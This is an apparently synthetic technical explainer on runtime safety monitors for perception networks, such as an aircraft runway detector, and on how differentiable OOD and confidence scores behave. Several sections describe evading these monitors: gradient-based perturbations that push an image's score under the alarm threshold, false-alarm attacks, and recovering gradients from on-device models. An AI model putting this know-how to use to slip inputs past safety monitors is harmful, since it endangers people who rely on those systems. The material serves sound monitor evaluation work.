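# Differentiable confidence and out-of-distribution scores in safety monitors for machine perception: their use and their manipulation

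## What is a safety monitor's score, and what does it mean to have its gradient?

A safety monitor, or runtime monitor, observes a perception network during operation and raises an alarm when the rest of the system should not rely on the network's output. A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into estimates of what surrounds a machine, such as where the pedestrians are or where the runway begins. Monitors come from ordinary safety engineering. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an industrial robot, where a monitor can compare the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. This rule follows directly from the requirement that the robot must not hit anyone. Nobody can write a comparable rule for the raw pixels of a photograph,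 so many monitors for perception networks compute a number, the score, from the image or from the network's response to it, and raise the alarm when the score crosses a limit.

A perception system still needs a safety monitor even if it is tested before deployment. Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, tests are only one part of verification because they cannot show the absence of errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) adds that the problem is worse for trained networks, since good results on a test set may reveal little about images that the set does not cover.

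Many of these scores are differentiable, which means that software can calculate how a small change in any pixel would affect the score. Engineers can use that calculation to study a monitor, and attackers can use it to defeat one.

### From the camera to the alarm

Runway detection during landing is a convenient example because *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) builds several monitors around one network for this task. A camera on the approaching aircraft takes an image, the network draws a box around the runway, and a landing system can work out the aircraft's position from where the runway lies in the image. The network is YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector trained on synthetic approach images generated with Google Earth Studio.

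The camera first forms a digital image, which software may clean up, for example by removing noise. The image then passes through the layers of the network. Each layer produces intermediate values, called internal activations, and the last layer produces the output, which consists of one or more boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The confidence score is a number meant to track how likely the detection is to be correct. Further software then deletes overlapping boxes. A monitor can use the image, the internal activations or the output, as Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) explain in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*. It computes its score from this data and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is on the wrong side of the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the system switches to a fallback.

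A conventional monitor can often measure the state it checks, but Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that a perception monitor has no ground truth during operation against which to compare a detected object. A missed object, a ghost object or a box of the wrong size all look like ordinary output, so the monitor's score is indirect evidence of an error. The score also has to arrive in time, because a car keeps moving towards whatever its network has missed. If the perception module handles ten images a second, each image that passes before the alarm adds a tenth of a second of travel.

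Researchers have paid less attention to what happens after the alarm. The runway experiment stops when the monitor rejects the image, and according to Ferreira and colleagues, most studies of monitors also end with a flag. They add that systems that depend on vision usually fall back on handing control to a human driver or on emergency braking. A handover is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and braking can be unsafe on a motorway. A false alarm can therefore be dangerous, and an attacker may want to cause one.

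### Three kinds of monitoring

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the threat that each is meant to catch.

Operational design domain (ODD) monitoring checks whether the system is operating under the conditions it was designed for. For the runway detector, these include clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and with no more than 10 degrees of roll to either side. The monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude, as satellite navigation and inertial sensors would supply them, with the limits of the cone. It does not check the weather, because the dataset has no weather records. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (about 64%) fell inside the cone, and the team discarded the rest before training.

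Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitoring looks for inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution. The runway version measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It fits a statistical distribution to each property over the training images and marks off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. An image with any property in the extreme range triggers the alarm before the network processes it.

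Out-of-model-scope monitoring looks for inputs on which the monitored network fails. The runway version reads the network's logits, the values in the last layer before the final output. To build the monitor, the team collected the logits of correct detections, grouped them, and enclosed the groups in boxes. In flight, logits outside all the boxes would raise an alarm. This monitor is a post-hoc detector, meaning that engineers add it to a trained network without changing its weights.

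The three monitors run in sequence, with the ODD monitor and then the OOD monitor before the network, and the logit check after it. EASA, the European aviation regulator, divides monitoring slightly differently. According to Valentin and colleagues, its guidance lists three things to monitor: the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation.

Dario and colleagues reserve "OOD monitor" for methods that look only at the input, because an unusual activation might come from an unusual image or from the network's error on a normal one. Most of the machine-learning literature also uses "OOD detection" when the score comes from the activations or the output. In this wider sense, an OOD score is any number that measures how unlike the training data an input appears. Below, a higher OOD score means a more unusual input. Confidence scores run the other way, so a low value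 is grounds for an alarm.

### An unusual input is not a wrong output

A detector may predict a correct box for a bright runway image unlike any in its training set, and a wrong box for an ordinary image. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by defining a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. Retraining or replacing the network changes the scope but not the in-distribution set, which depends only on the data.

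Their experiments concern image classification, not landing. The network classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly. When the researchers increased the brightness by a factor of two, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then to 55.2% at a factor of three and 37.9% at four. The images don't become out-of-distribution at any obvious point on that scale. A monitor that rejected every image from factor two upwards would discard many correct answers.

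The opposite failure, accepting an image that the network gets wrong, is more dangerous. The team used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every in-distribution one, across 27 datasets and two network designs. Even when the OOD images showed entirely new kinds of object, so that the network could not be right, the median share of the network's errors that the detector caught was below 93%. It missed the errors on in-distribution images, which it accepts by definition. The share was lower still when the OOD images were blurred, brightened or deliberately attacked.

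Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. This is a persuasive rule for evaluation, but OOD scores can still be useful because networks tend to perform worse on unfamiliar data. Images that an attacker has altered are hard to place in either scheme. Guérin and colleagues count them as OOD data, while Dario and colleagues cite them as an example of in-distribution errors because they look normal to a human observer.

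### Threshold, AUROC and FPR95

A monitor raises an alarm only when its score crosses a threshold, and choosing that threshold means trading missed alarms against false ones. The following scores, for 20 ordinary approach images and 5 unusual ones, are invented.

| Images | OOD scores, in rising order | Accepted at a threshold of 0.50 | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in-distribution | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.38, 0.42, 0.50, 0.80 | 19 | 1 |
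| 5 OOD | 0.33, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 | 2 | 3 |

With the alarm set to sound above 0.50, the monitor accepts 19 of the 20 ordinary images, or 95%, and two of the five unusual ones. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs a monitor accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so here it is 40%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", a name that comes from papers that treat in-distribution images as the positives. Ferreira and colleagues count rejected bad inputs as the positives and report the share rejected, which would be 60% for the same monitor.

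AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution input. The OOD image has the higher score in 91 of the 100 such pairs in the table, so the AUROC is 91%. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and below 50% the monitor tends to score in-distribution inputs as more unusual than OOD inputs.

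The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same monitor. Suppose someone alters the OOD image with a score of 0.60 until it scores 0.49. AUROC falls only from 91% to 90%, but the image now passes without an alarm, and FPR95 rises from 40% to 60%. An attacker only needs to get one image across the threshold, which doesn't require upsetting the whole ranking.

The meaning of an AUROC or FPR95 figure also depends on what the monitor had to separate. *Average of Pruning* (2023) uses both metrics for telling OOD images from ordinary ones and for telling misclassified images from correctly classified ones. Valentin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 for a monitor of their own runway network. Their test compared images containing the runway with crops of the same scenes that left all four runway corners outside the frame. The result is good evidence that the monitor detects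 an absent runway, but much weaker evidence that it would detect a runway in the wrong place.

### The input gradient

Software represents an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Valentin and colleagues use, has 150,528 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. If one of these numbers increases very slightly and the others stay the same, the resulting change in the score divided by the change in the number is approximately the derivative of the score with respect to that number. The input gradient is the list of all 150,528 derivatives. It gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the score fastest.

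Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train networks, computes all 150,528 derivatives together by working backwards from the score through the layers, so there is no need to repeat the experiment for each input value. This takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Training uses derivatives with respect to the network's weights for a fixed image, whereas the input gradient consists of derivatives with respect to the image's values, with the weights held fixed.

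If x is the image, s(x) its score, g the gradient and δ a small change to the image, then

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Now suppose that no entry may change by more than ε. Under this approximation, the score falls most when every entry moves by the full ε against the sign of its derivative, and the fall equals ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Each pixel's effect can be tiny and the total still large, because there are so many pixels. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an average absolute derivative of only 0.0001, and ε at 4/255, the score would fall by about 0.24. The invented image's score would drop from 0.60 to 0.36, well below the threshold. Real scores are not linear, so the approximation holds only near the starting image, and a thorough search takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

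Some monitors take such a step themselves. ODIN, a widely used OOD detector for image classifiers, slightly changes each image in the direction that raises the probability of the network's predicted class before computing the score. This tends to raise the scores of in-distribution images more than those of others. Cheng and colleagues call this step the dual of an adversarial perturbation, which lowers that probability.

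### Three questions about access

The phrase "the score has a gradient" can refer to three separate facts, and discussions often run them together.

One question is mathematical, namely whether the score is a differentiable function of the image. The runway monitors differ in this respect. The ODD monitor uses position and attitude, not pixels, so changing the image does not affect it. The box test on the logits does depend on the image, but its output is yes or no, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. A designer could get a graded score by replacing the test with the distance from the logits to the nearest box. Valentin and colleagues faced a similar choice with their monitor, which decomposes the network's internal representation into 512 learned features and records only whether each one is present. Using the strength of each feature also gave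 a working monitor, but they preferred the yes-or-no version because it was simpler to fit and interpret.

A developer may be unable to compute the gradient in the deployed software, because programs that run a finished network often leave out the code for computing derivatives. TensorFlow Lite, a common format for networks on phones, does not support gradient computation, as Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) note in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*. A developer who still has the original training version can compute the gradient there, but the deployed copy may use less precise arithmetic and so be a slightly different function. A developer who rents the network from someone else may not have the training version. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024), which studies text classifiers, notes that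 techniques that need the model's parameters are of little use when a provider offers the model only through an online interface.

Whether an attacker can get the gradient is a question of security, and the attacker's access may differ from the developer's. Zhou and colleagues wrote a tool that converts TensorFlow Lite models back into a form that supports gradients, and it succeeded on 92.6% of 244 models. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) reports that ordinary conversion tools were enough to mount gradient attacks on unprotected models of this kind, and that scrambling the model's structure stopped the existing tools. Both works show that a file format without gradients does not by itself secure a model, but they deal with on-device models such as those in mobile apps, and extracting a network from an aircraft may be much harder.

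A score is gradient-accessible to an analyst who can compute its input gradient, exactly or to a close approximation. The same score can be gradient-accessible to the manufacturer but not to an outsider. If the manufacturer bought the component, the reverse can be true.

### What the gradient is for, and the vocabulary of attacks

Engineers want the gradient because it may help to explain an alarm and because it makes searching for worst cases practical. If the runway monitor rejects an apparently normal approach, the largest derivatives show which pixels the score is most sensitive to, and these might lie on the runway markings or on a patch of haze in the corner. Random noise rarely produces the small change that would most mislead a monitor, but a search that follows the gradient finds it quickly, so the team can find the weakness before the aircraft flies.

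A test engineer looking for the smallest change that silences an alarm would run the same program on the same gradient as an attacker who wants to silence it. Withholding the gradient from outsiders to prevent such attacks may produce only gradient masking, a condition in which gradients are missing or useless to an attacker but inputs that fool the system still exist.

Researchers classify attacks partly by what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), has separate headings for white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has limited access and can typically only submit images and observe the results. A transfer attack needs no gradient from the target. The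 attacker builds or obtains a similar network, uses full access to it to compute a harmful change to an image, and applies that change to the target, hoping it works there too.

The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε) in the formula above, is the largest change that an attack may make to any pixel. Digital images usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets every value move up or down by at most four steps, which people often fail to notice. Results under different budgets are not directly comparable. This kind of budget applies to an attacker who can alter the digital image everywhere at once, unlike someone painting lines on a road.

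A missed-alarm attack makes the monitor accept what it should flag, and a false-alarm attack makes it flag what it should accept. On a landing aircraft, a missed alarm could let an incorrect runway location into the position estimate, while repeated false alarms would take the vision system out of use during the approach. An attack is adaptive if its designer knew about the monitor and planned for it. Many published attacks target only the perception network, so a monitor that catches them has not yet been tested against an adaptive attack.

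## Which monitor scores can be differentiated?

Engineers and attackers can follow a score's gradient only if the score is differentiable. Most common scores for image classifiers are, because they are smooth functions of the network's logits or internal activations. Other monitors use scores that change in steps, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

By the chain rule, the gradient of a score with respect to the image is the product of two derivatives, that of the score with respect to the logits or activations and that of the logits or activations with respect to the image. The second is a property of the network and is the same for every score that uses the same layer. The gradients of such scores therefore differ only in the first derivative, which is simple enough to work out by hand.

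### Maximum softmax probability

A classifier with m classes produces m logits, z₁ to zₘ. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)).

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these. It is the earliest of the standard confidence scores and still a common baseline. Since high confidence counts as normal, the OOD score is 1 minus the MSP. If class 1 has the largest logit, and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the image, then

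s = 1 − p₁

∇s = −p₁ × [p₂(∇z₁ − ∇z₂) + … + pₘ(∇z₁ − ∇zₘ)].

Each term in the brackets is the difference between the top class and one rival, multiplied by the rival's probability. The score depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. When the rivals have almost no probability, the gradient is close to zero however strongly the logits respond to the image, which is known as saturation.

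### Energy

The energy score combines all the logits without first turning them into probabilities. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, give the standard form as

E = −T log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T)),

where T, the temperature, is a constant that the designer chooses. Large logits make the energy strongly negative, so a higher energy means a more unusual image and the sign needs no conversion.

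To find the gradient, set T to 1. The derivative of a logarithm is 1 divided by its argument, which here is the sum of exponentials. The derivative of the sum is exp(z₁)∇z₁ + … + exp(zₘ)∇zₘ. Dividing the second by the first turns each exponential into a softmax probability, which leaves

∇E = −(p₁∇z₁ + … + pₘ∇zₘ).

The energy gradient is minus the probability-weighted sum of the logit gradients. The same formula holds at other temperatures, with the probabilities computed from the logits divided by T. The weights always add up to 1, so they cannot all shrink towards zero as the weights in the MSP gradient do.

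Suppose a network with three classes returns the logits (10, 0, 0). The softmax probabilities are about 0.99991, 0.000045 and 0.000045. The derivative of the top probability (the MSP) with respect to its own logit is p₁(1 − p₁), or about 0.00009. The derivative of the energy with respect to the same logit is −p₁, or about −1, which is about 11,000 times larger in magnitude. If the top logit drops from 10 to 9, the MSP falls from 0.99991 to 0.99975, while the energy rises from about −10 to −9.

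A tiny gradient can still be useful, because a search that moves every pixel by a fixed amount uses only the signs of the derivatives. But rounding can reduce the gradient to zero, which leaves no signs to use. If the top logit leads by about 20, single-precision arithmetic stores the top probability as exactly 1, so p₁(1 − p₁) is exactly zero.

A simple remedy is to differentiate the logarithm of 1 − p₁, computed directly from the logits. Its derivative with respect to the top logit is −p₁, the same as for the energy. The monitor's decisions stay the same, because a threshold of 0.05 on 1 − p₁ is equivalent to a threshold of log 0.05 on its logarithm. The MSP's weak gradient is therefore largely due to the scale on which people write the score, and is a poor reason to believe that the score is hard to change.

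Dividing each logit by a temperature T also reduces saturation, and *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) defines the MSP this way. With T = 10, the top probability in the example falls to 0.58 and its derivative rises to about 0.024, roughly 270 times the original value. Unlike the logarithm, a temperature can change which of two images is scored as more unusual, so adding one creates a different monitor.

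Whether energy is the better detector can depend on the classifier. Gursoy and Mansard tested both scores on four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Energy had the higher AUROC on the two convolutional networks, by about 5 points on one of them, but the lower AUROC on the two vision transformers, by up to about 9 points.

### Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis distance

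The Mahalanobis distance is a measure of how far an image's internal activations lie from those of the training images. The usual choice is the second-to-last layer, whose values form a feature vector h. As Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, describes the method, the designer computes the mean feature vector μₖ of each class and one covariance matrix C for all classes together. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. Sharing it avoids estimating a large matrix from the few examples in each class. The distance to class k is

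MDₖ = (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ),

which is a squared distance, and the OOD score is the smallest MDₖ over all classes. If class k is the nearest, the input gradient is

∇s = 2 Jᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ),

where J holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the image. The gradient in feature space doubles when the features move twice as far from the class mean, so this score does not saturate on very unusual images. It is weakest for images close to a class mean.

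The inverse covariance makes the score most sensitive to features that hardly vary in training. In a hypothetical case with two uncorrelated features, a class mean of (0, 0), and variances of 1 and 0.01, an image with features (1, 0.1) lies one standard deviation from the mean in each, so its score is 1 + 1 = 2. The derivative is 2 for the first feature and 20 for the second. A small shift in the second feature therefore changes the score about ten times as much as an equal shift in the first, although the two features contribute equally to the score.

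The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single background distribution, which the designer fits to all training images without regard to class:

RMDₖ = MDₖ − MD₀.

The gradient of the relative score is the gradient of the class distance minus that of the background distance. In the invented case, suppose that the background also has mean (0, 0), with variances of 4 and 0.01, because the classes differ only in the first feature. The background distance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the relative score is 0.75. The derivative for the second feature falls from 20 to zero because that feature does not help distinguish the classes, while the derivative for the first falls only from 2 to 1.5.

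Fort compared these scores on a large vision transformer tuned to classify CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The OOD images came from CIFAR-10, a similar-looking set with different classes. On unaltered images the AUROC was 94.3% for the MSP, 98.0% for the Mahalanobis distance and 97.1% for the relative version. The comparison covers only one pair of datasets, but it shows that the features contained information missing from the top probability.

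All these scores have kinks, which are points where the class with the largest probability or the smallest distance changes. The score stays continuous at a kink, but its gradient jumps. An image almost never lies exactly on a kink, and software for training networks uses the gradient of whichever class is currently selected.

### Scores that contain a gradient

Some detectors compute a gradient on every image as part of the score. In *FOOD*, Amit, Levy and colleagues (2020) describe the general method used by one family of these detectors. They compute the gradient of a basic score, add a small multiple of it to the image or subtract it, and score the altered image. This works if the change affects OOD images differently from in-distribution ones.

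ODIN perturbs the input to raise the top probability and also applies a temperature. Its benefit on unattacked images is doubtful. Chen and colleagues report that, with a CIFAR-10 classifier, ODIN's AUROC averaged 86.3% over six OOD datasets, against 89.8% for the plain MSP. ODIN did better only on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like the training photographs. On CIFAR-100, it scored 82.2%, against 87.2% for MSP.

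Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the step raising the confidence of OOD images that resemble the training data, while barely changing the confidence of in-distribution images, which is already high. The (10, 0, 0) example fits this explanation, since a probability of 0.99991 can hardly rise.

PRO (perturbation-rectified OOD detection) moves the image in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues observed that a small adversarial change lowers confidence more when the image is OOD, so PRO searches around each image for the lowest confidence it can find. It repeatedly computes the gradient of the confidence and moves every pixel by a fixed step against the sign of its derivative. A step can overshoot and raise the confidence, so PRO records every value and returns the lowest, which corresponds to the highest OOD score found.

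Part of the argument for PRO is a proof about adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered by an attack. If this keeps the average worst-case training loss on in-distribution images below L, the average worst-case confidence on them stays above exp(−L). For a loss of 0.5, that is 61%. The proof assumes that the top probability belongs to the correct class. It sets no upper limit on confidence for OOD images, so the confidence gap between the two groups has been observed but not proved.

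Chen and colleagues found modest gains on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and larger ones on an adversarially trained network. The first row below uses MSP as the basic score. The second row uses generalised entropy (GEN), which also accounts for how the remaining probability is spread.

| Basic score | Ordinary network, without PRO | With PRO | Adversarially trained network, without PRO | With PRO |
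|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8% | 90.1% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| GEN | 90.3% | 91.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% |

These are average AUROC values over the same six OOD datasets. The choice of basic score and network matters as much as the search. On the ordinary network, a nearest-neighbour detector that uses no gradients scored 92.2%, slightly better than any version of PRO.

GradNorm uses the size of a gradient as the score. It compares the network's probabilities with a target that gives every class the same probability, and measures how strongly the resulting training loss pulls on the weights. If the network is undecided, its probabilities already match the target and the pull is zero, so a small gradient counts as unusual. In its usual form GradNorm considers only the weights of the last layer. The derivative for the weight that connects feature hⱼ to logit k is then (pₖ − 1/m)hⱼ. Adding up the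 absolute values gives

(|p₁ − 1/m| + … + |pₘ − 1/m|) × (|h₁| + |h₂| + …).

The first factor saturates as the MSP does. The second is the total size of the features, which does not saturate.

Gursoy and Mansard's ImageNet results show how much these methods depend on the network. The figures are AUROC percentages on unattacked images, averaged over two OOD datasets that resemble ImageNet and three that do not. The two groups are weighted equally. KNN is the nearest-neighbour detector, and TriScore is Gursoy and Mansard's combination of three scores.

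| Score | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | RegNet (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Swin-T (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.6 | 87.1 | 79.8 | 81.5 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 92.1 | 70.7 | 77.3 |
| ODIN | 82.1 | 89.4 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| GradNorm | 81.6 | 56.9 | 40.5 | 41.5 |
| PRO | 81.0 | 89.8 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| KNN | 80.6 | 90.3 | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| TriScore | 80.0 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 81.4 |

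GradNorm beats the MSP on ResNet-50 but does worse than chance on both transformers. ODIN beats the MSP on the convolutional networks but scores around 10 points below it on the transformers. PRO is the only gradient-based method in the table that beats the MSP on all four networks, by 0.4 to 2.7 points.

### The Boundary-Probe

One of the three scores in TriScore, the Boundary-Probe, is an estimate of how little the network's features would have to change before its decision became a toss-up. It starts from a margin Δ, the top logit minus the average of the next four. It then computes the gradient g of the margin with respect to the features in a late layer, not the pixels. If the margin changed linearly, the shortest move that brought it to zero would have length |Δ| / ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The Boundary-Probe squares this and takes the negative logarithm:

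BP = −log(Δ² / ‖g‖²).

Two images can have the same margin of 4 but gradients of length 2 and 8. Their estimated distances to the decision boundary are then 2 and 0.5, and their Boundary-Probe scores are −1.4 and 1.4. The MSP might be similar for both images, but the second image's higher Boundary-Probe score indicates that its prediction is more fragile. The full method also adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, and averages the score over the original image, its mirror image and a slightly cropped copy.

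The gradient's length depends on the units of the chosen layer. The median length was 0.20 on ResNet-50 and 5.81 on RegNet, so a threshold set for one network would be meaningless on another. TriScore deals with this by expressing each component score in standard deviations from that score's average on in-distribution images.

On unattacked images, the Boundary-Probe adds little to simpler scores. Gursoy and Mansard report an average AUROC of 84.5% for it, against 84.0% for the margin alone and 55.7% for GradNorm. That half-point gain is uncertain because a second table in the same work puts the Boundary-Probe at 76.8%. Different ways of averaging do not explain the gap, since the tables also disagree on the result for ResNet-50 on the same OOD dataset, photographs of plants and animals. One table gives 88.0% and the other 76.3%, and Gursoy and Mansard do not explain the difference.

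Gursoy and Mansard also checked whether the Boundary-Probe merely repeats the MSP. On ordinary images, the two scores were strongly correlated. After they removed the part of the Boundary-Probe score that the MSP could predict, the remainder was only slightly better than chance at finding misclassified images, with an AUROC between 52% and 59%. They argue that the Boundary-Probe's value lies in detecting attacked images.

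### Why a second derivative appears

The Boundary-Probe can be rewritten as log ‖g‖² − log Δ². Differentiating the second term is routine. The first term contains a gradient, g, so differentiating it requires a second derivative, which describes how g changes as the image changes.

The full table of second derivatives of a score with respect to a 224 by 224 colour image would have 150,528 × 150,528 entries, about 23 billion. Software can avoid computing this table by running backpropagation on the backpropagation step itself, which gives only the combination of entries needed for the gradient. This takes more time and memory than an ordinary backward pass, and some of the operations in a network may not support it. When Gursoy and Mansard attacked their own detector, they avoided this extra step by treating ‖g‖² as a constant in the backward pass.

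Second derivatives can also be zero. Many networks are built from piecewise linear operations, so each logit, as a function of the image, resembles a surface made of flat facets. The gradient of a logit is constant within a facet, so the derivative of the gradient's length is zero there, and the constant-denominator shortcut loses nothing except at the edges between facets. Networks with smooth activation functions or certain normalisation layers, including most transformers, do have useful second derivatives.

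GradNorm does not need second derivatives in its last-layer form, because the formula above replaces the inner gradient with probabilities and features. For detectors that alter the image first, the need for second derivatives depends on how they alter it. If the detector adds a multiple of the raw gradient, as in the general recipe from Amit and colleagues, an exact derivative of the final score includes a second-derivative term. PRO uses only the signs of the gradient. These signs stay constant under small changes to the original image, except where a derivative passes through zero, so the altered image changes by the same amount as the original. The gradient of the final score is then the gradient of the basic score at the altered image.

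### Scores with changing pieces

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the feature vectors of the training images and measures the distance from a new image's features h to, say, the tenth-closest of them, r. As long as r stays the tenth-closest, the distance is differentiable:

∇s = Jᵀ (h − r) / ‖h − r‖.

The gradient in feature space points directly away from r and always has length 1, however unusual the image is. If the image changes enough that another stored vector becomes the tenth-closest, the gradient's direction changes abruptly but the score does not jump. An analyst can therefore find the neighbour with any search program, even one that does not support gradients, and then differentiate the distance to that neighbour.

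A median over noisy copies is also differentiable only in pieces. The monitor adds random noise to several copies of the image, scores each copy, and takes the middle score. Suppose five copies score 0.41, 0.47, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.90. The median is 0.52, and for small changes its gradient is the gradient of that copy's score. Lowering the 0.90 to 0.70 would not change the median. If the middle copy's score falls below 0.47, another copy becomes the middle one, and the gradient switches to that copy's score. The gradient behaves this way only if the noise stays the same from one run to the next. If the monitor draws new noise each time, the gradient also changes each time, and the analyst has to average over many draws.

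### Scores that change in steps

A box monitor records the range of values that each neuron takes on the training data, then checks whether the neuron's value for a new image falls within that range. The logit check on the runway detector works this way. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Henzinger and colleagues, who built such intervals for classifiers.

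Hashemi and colleagues built a version for an object detector trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes recorded from a car. For each neuron in a late layer, they computed the mean and standard deviation over 500 training images and set the interval at about two standard deviations on either side of the mean. The score is the share of neurons whose values fall outside their intervals. If a neuron's values follow a bell curve, roughly 5% of them fall outside, so an ordinary image would have about 50 of 1,000 neurons outside, and a monitor that required every neuron to stay inside would raise an alarm on almost every image. With 1,000 neurons, the score can change only in steps of 0.001, and its gradient is zero between steps.

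To choose a threshold, Hashemi and colleagues set aside 100 further images and calculated the share that scored at least as high as the new image. Like the score, this share changes in steps, in this case of one percentage point. Changing a pixel might push a neuron closer to the edge of its interval without affecting the score or the share.

As with the runway detector's logit check, an engineer can get a gradient by using a distance instead, here the total distance by which neurons fall outside their intervals. Hashemi and colleagues mention a follow-up to the work of Henzinger and colleagues that uses distances this way. The gradient shows how to change an image to suppress an alarm. It doesn't help with causing a false alarm on an image whose neurons are all inside their intervals, because the total distance is zero and stays zero under small changes. That search would need another measure,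 such as the distance to the nearest interval edge.

Activation-pattern monitors reduce each neuron's activation to one or more bits, for example 1 if the value is positive and 0 if not. The monitor stores the patterns that occur in training and raises an alarm when an input produces an unfamiliar one. When a neuron's value is close to the threshold, a very small change to the image can flip its bit, which leads to false alarms.

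Cheng's *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* deals with this problem when the monitor is built. For each training image, the method bounds the value that every neuron could take if the input, or an intermediate layer, changed by a limited amount. If a neuron could range from −0.1 to 0.3, either bit is possible, so the monitor has to accept both. The guarantee covers small changes to the training images but not new images in general. Accepting more patterns may also let more unusual inputs through. The method allows several bits per neuron. Two bits, for instance, could distinguish four ranges of values, which makes the steps finer but does not remove them.

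A score that changes in steps can also lose information that would have helped detection. The third component of TriScore checks whether the prediction stays stable when the software mirrors or crops the image. A simple version counts how often the predicted class changes. Another compares the full sets of probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a differentiable measure of the difference between two distributions. Gursoy and Mansard found that the divergence was the better detector on unattacked images, with an average AUROC of 78.7%, compared with 63.3% for the count.

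### Cost and deployed software

Most scores need only a forward pass during operation, and the engineer can compute their gradients later on a workstation. ODIN, PRO and the Boundary-Probe need a backward pass for every image during operation. The table lists the computation needed to produce each score, excluding the computation needed to differentiate it.

| Score | Computed from | Input gradient | Cost per image |
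|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Logits | Smooth apart from kinks; nearly zero at high confidence | One forward pass |
| Energy | Logits | Smooth; weights always add up to 1 | One forward pass |
| Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis | Features, class means, covariance | Smooth apart from kinks; grows with distance | One forward pass and matrix arithmetic |
| ODIN | Probabilities of an altered image | That of the MSP at the altered image | Two forward passes, one backward |
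| PRO | Lowest confidence found nearby | That of the basic score at the image selected | One forward and one backward pass per step |
| GradNorm (last layer) | Probabilities and size of features | Smooth apart from kinks | One forward pass, plus a short backward pass in some software |
| Boundary-Probe | Margin and its gradient in a late layer | Exact form needs second derivatives | Three forward passes, three partial backward passes |
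| Nearest-neighbour distance | Features and stored training features | Changes direction when the neighbour changes | One forward pass and a search |
| Median over noisy copies | Any basic score | That of the middle copy | One forward pass per copy |
| Share of neurons outside intervals | Activations | Zero, except at jumps | One forward pass |
| Activation pattern | Activations reduced to bits | Zero, except at jumps | One forward pass and a lookup |

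Measured times depend heavily on the implementation. Amit and colleagues found that detectors that edit the image by backpropagation took more than four times as long as their own, which runs in about the same time as the MSP. Gursoy and Mansard timed a CIFAR-10 benchmark on a single H100 graphics processor and found smaller differences between most detectors. The MSP took 26 seconds, ODIN 39, GradNorm 47, TriScore 65 and PRO 69, although the figure for PRO includes some setup. The nearest-neighbour detector, which does not use gradients, was the slowest at 380 seconds. For ImageNet, it would also have to store 1.28 million feature vectors, which take up 3.9 to 15.5 gigabytes depending on the network.

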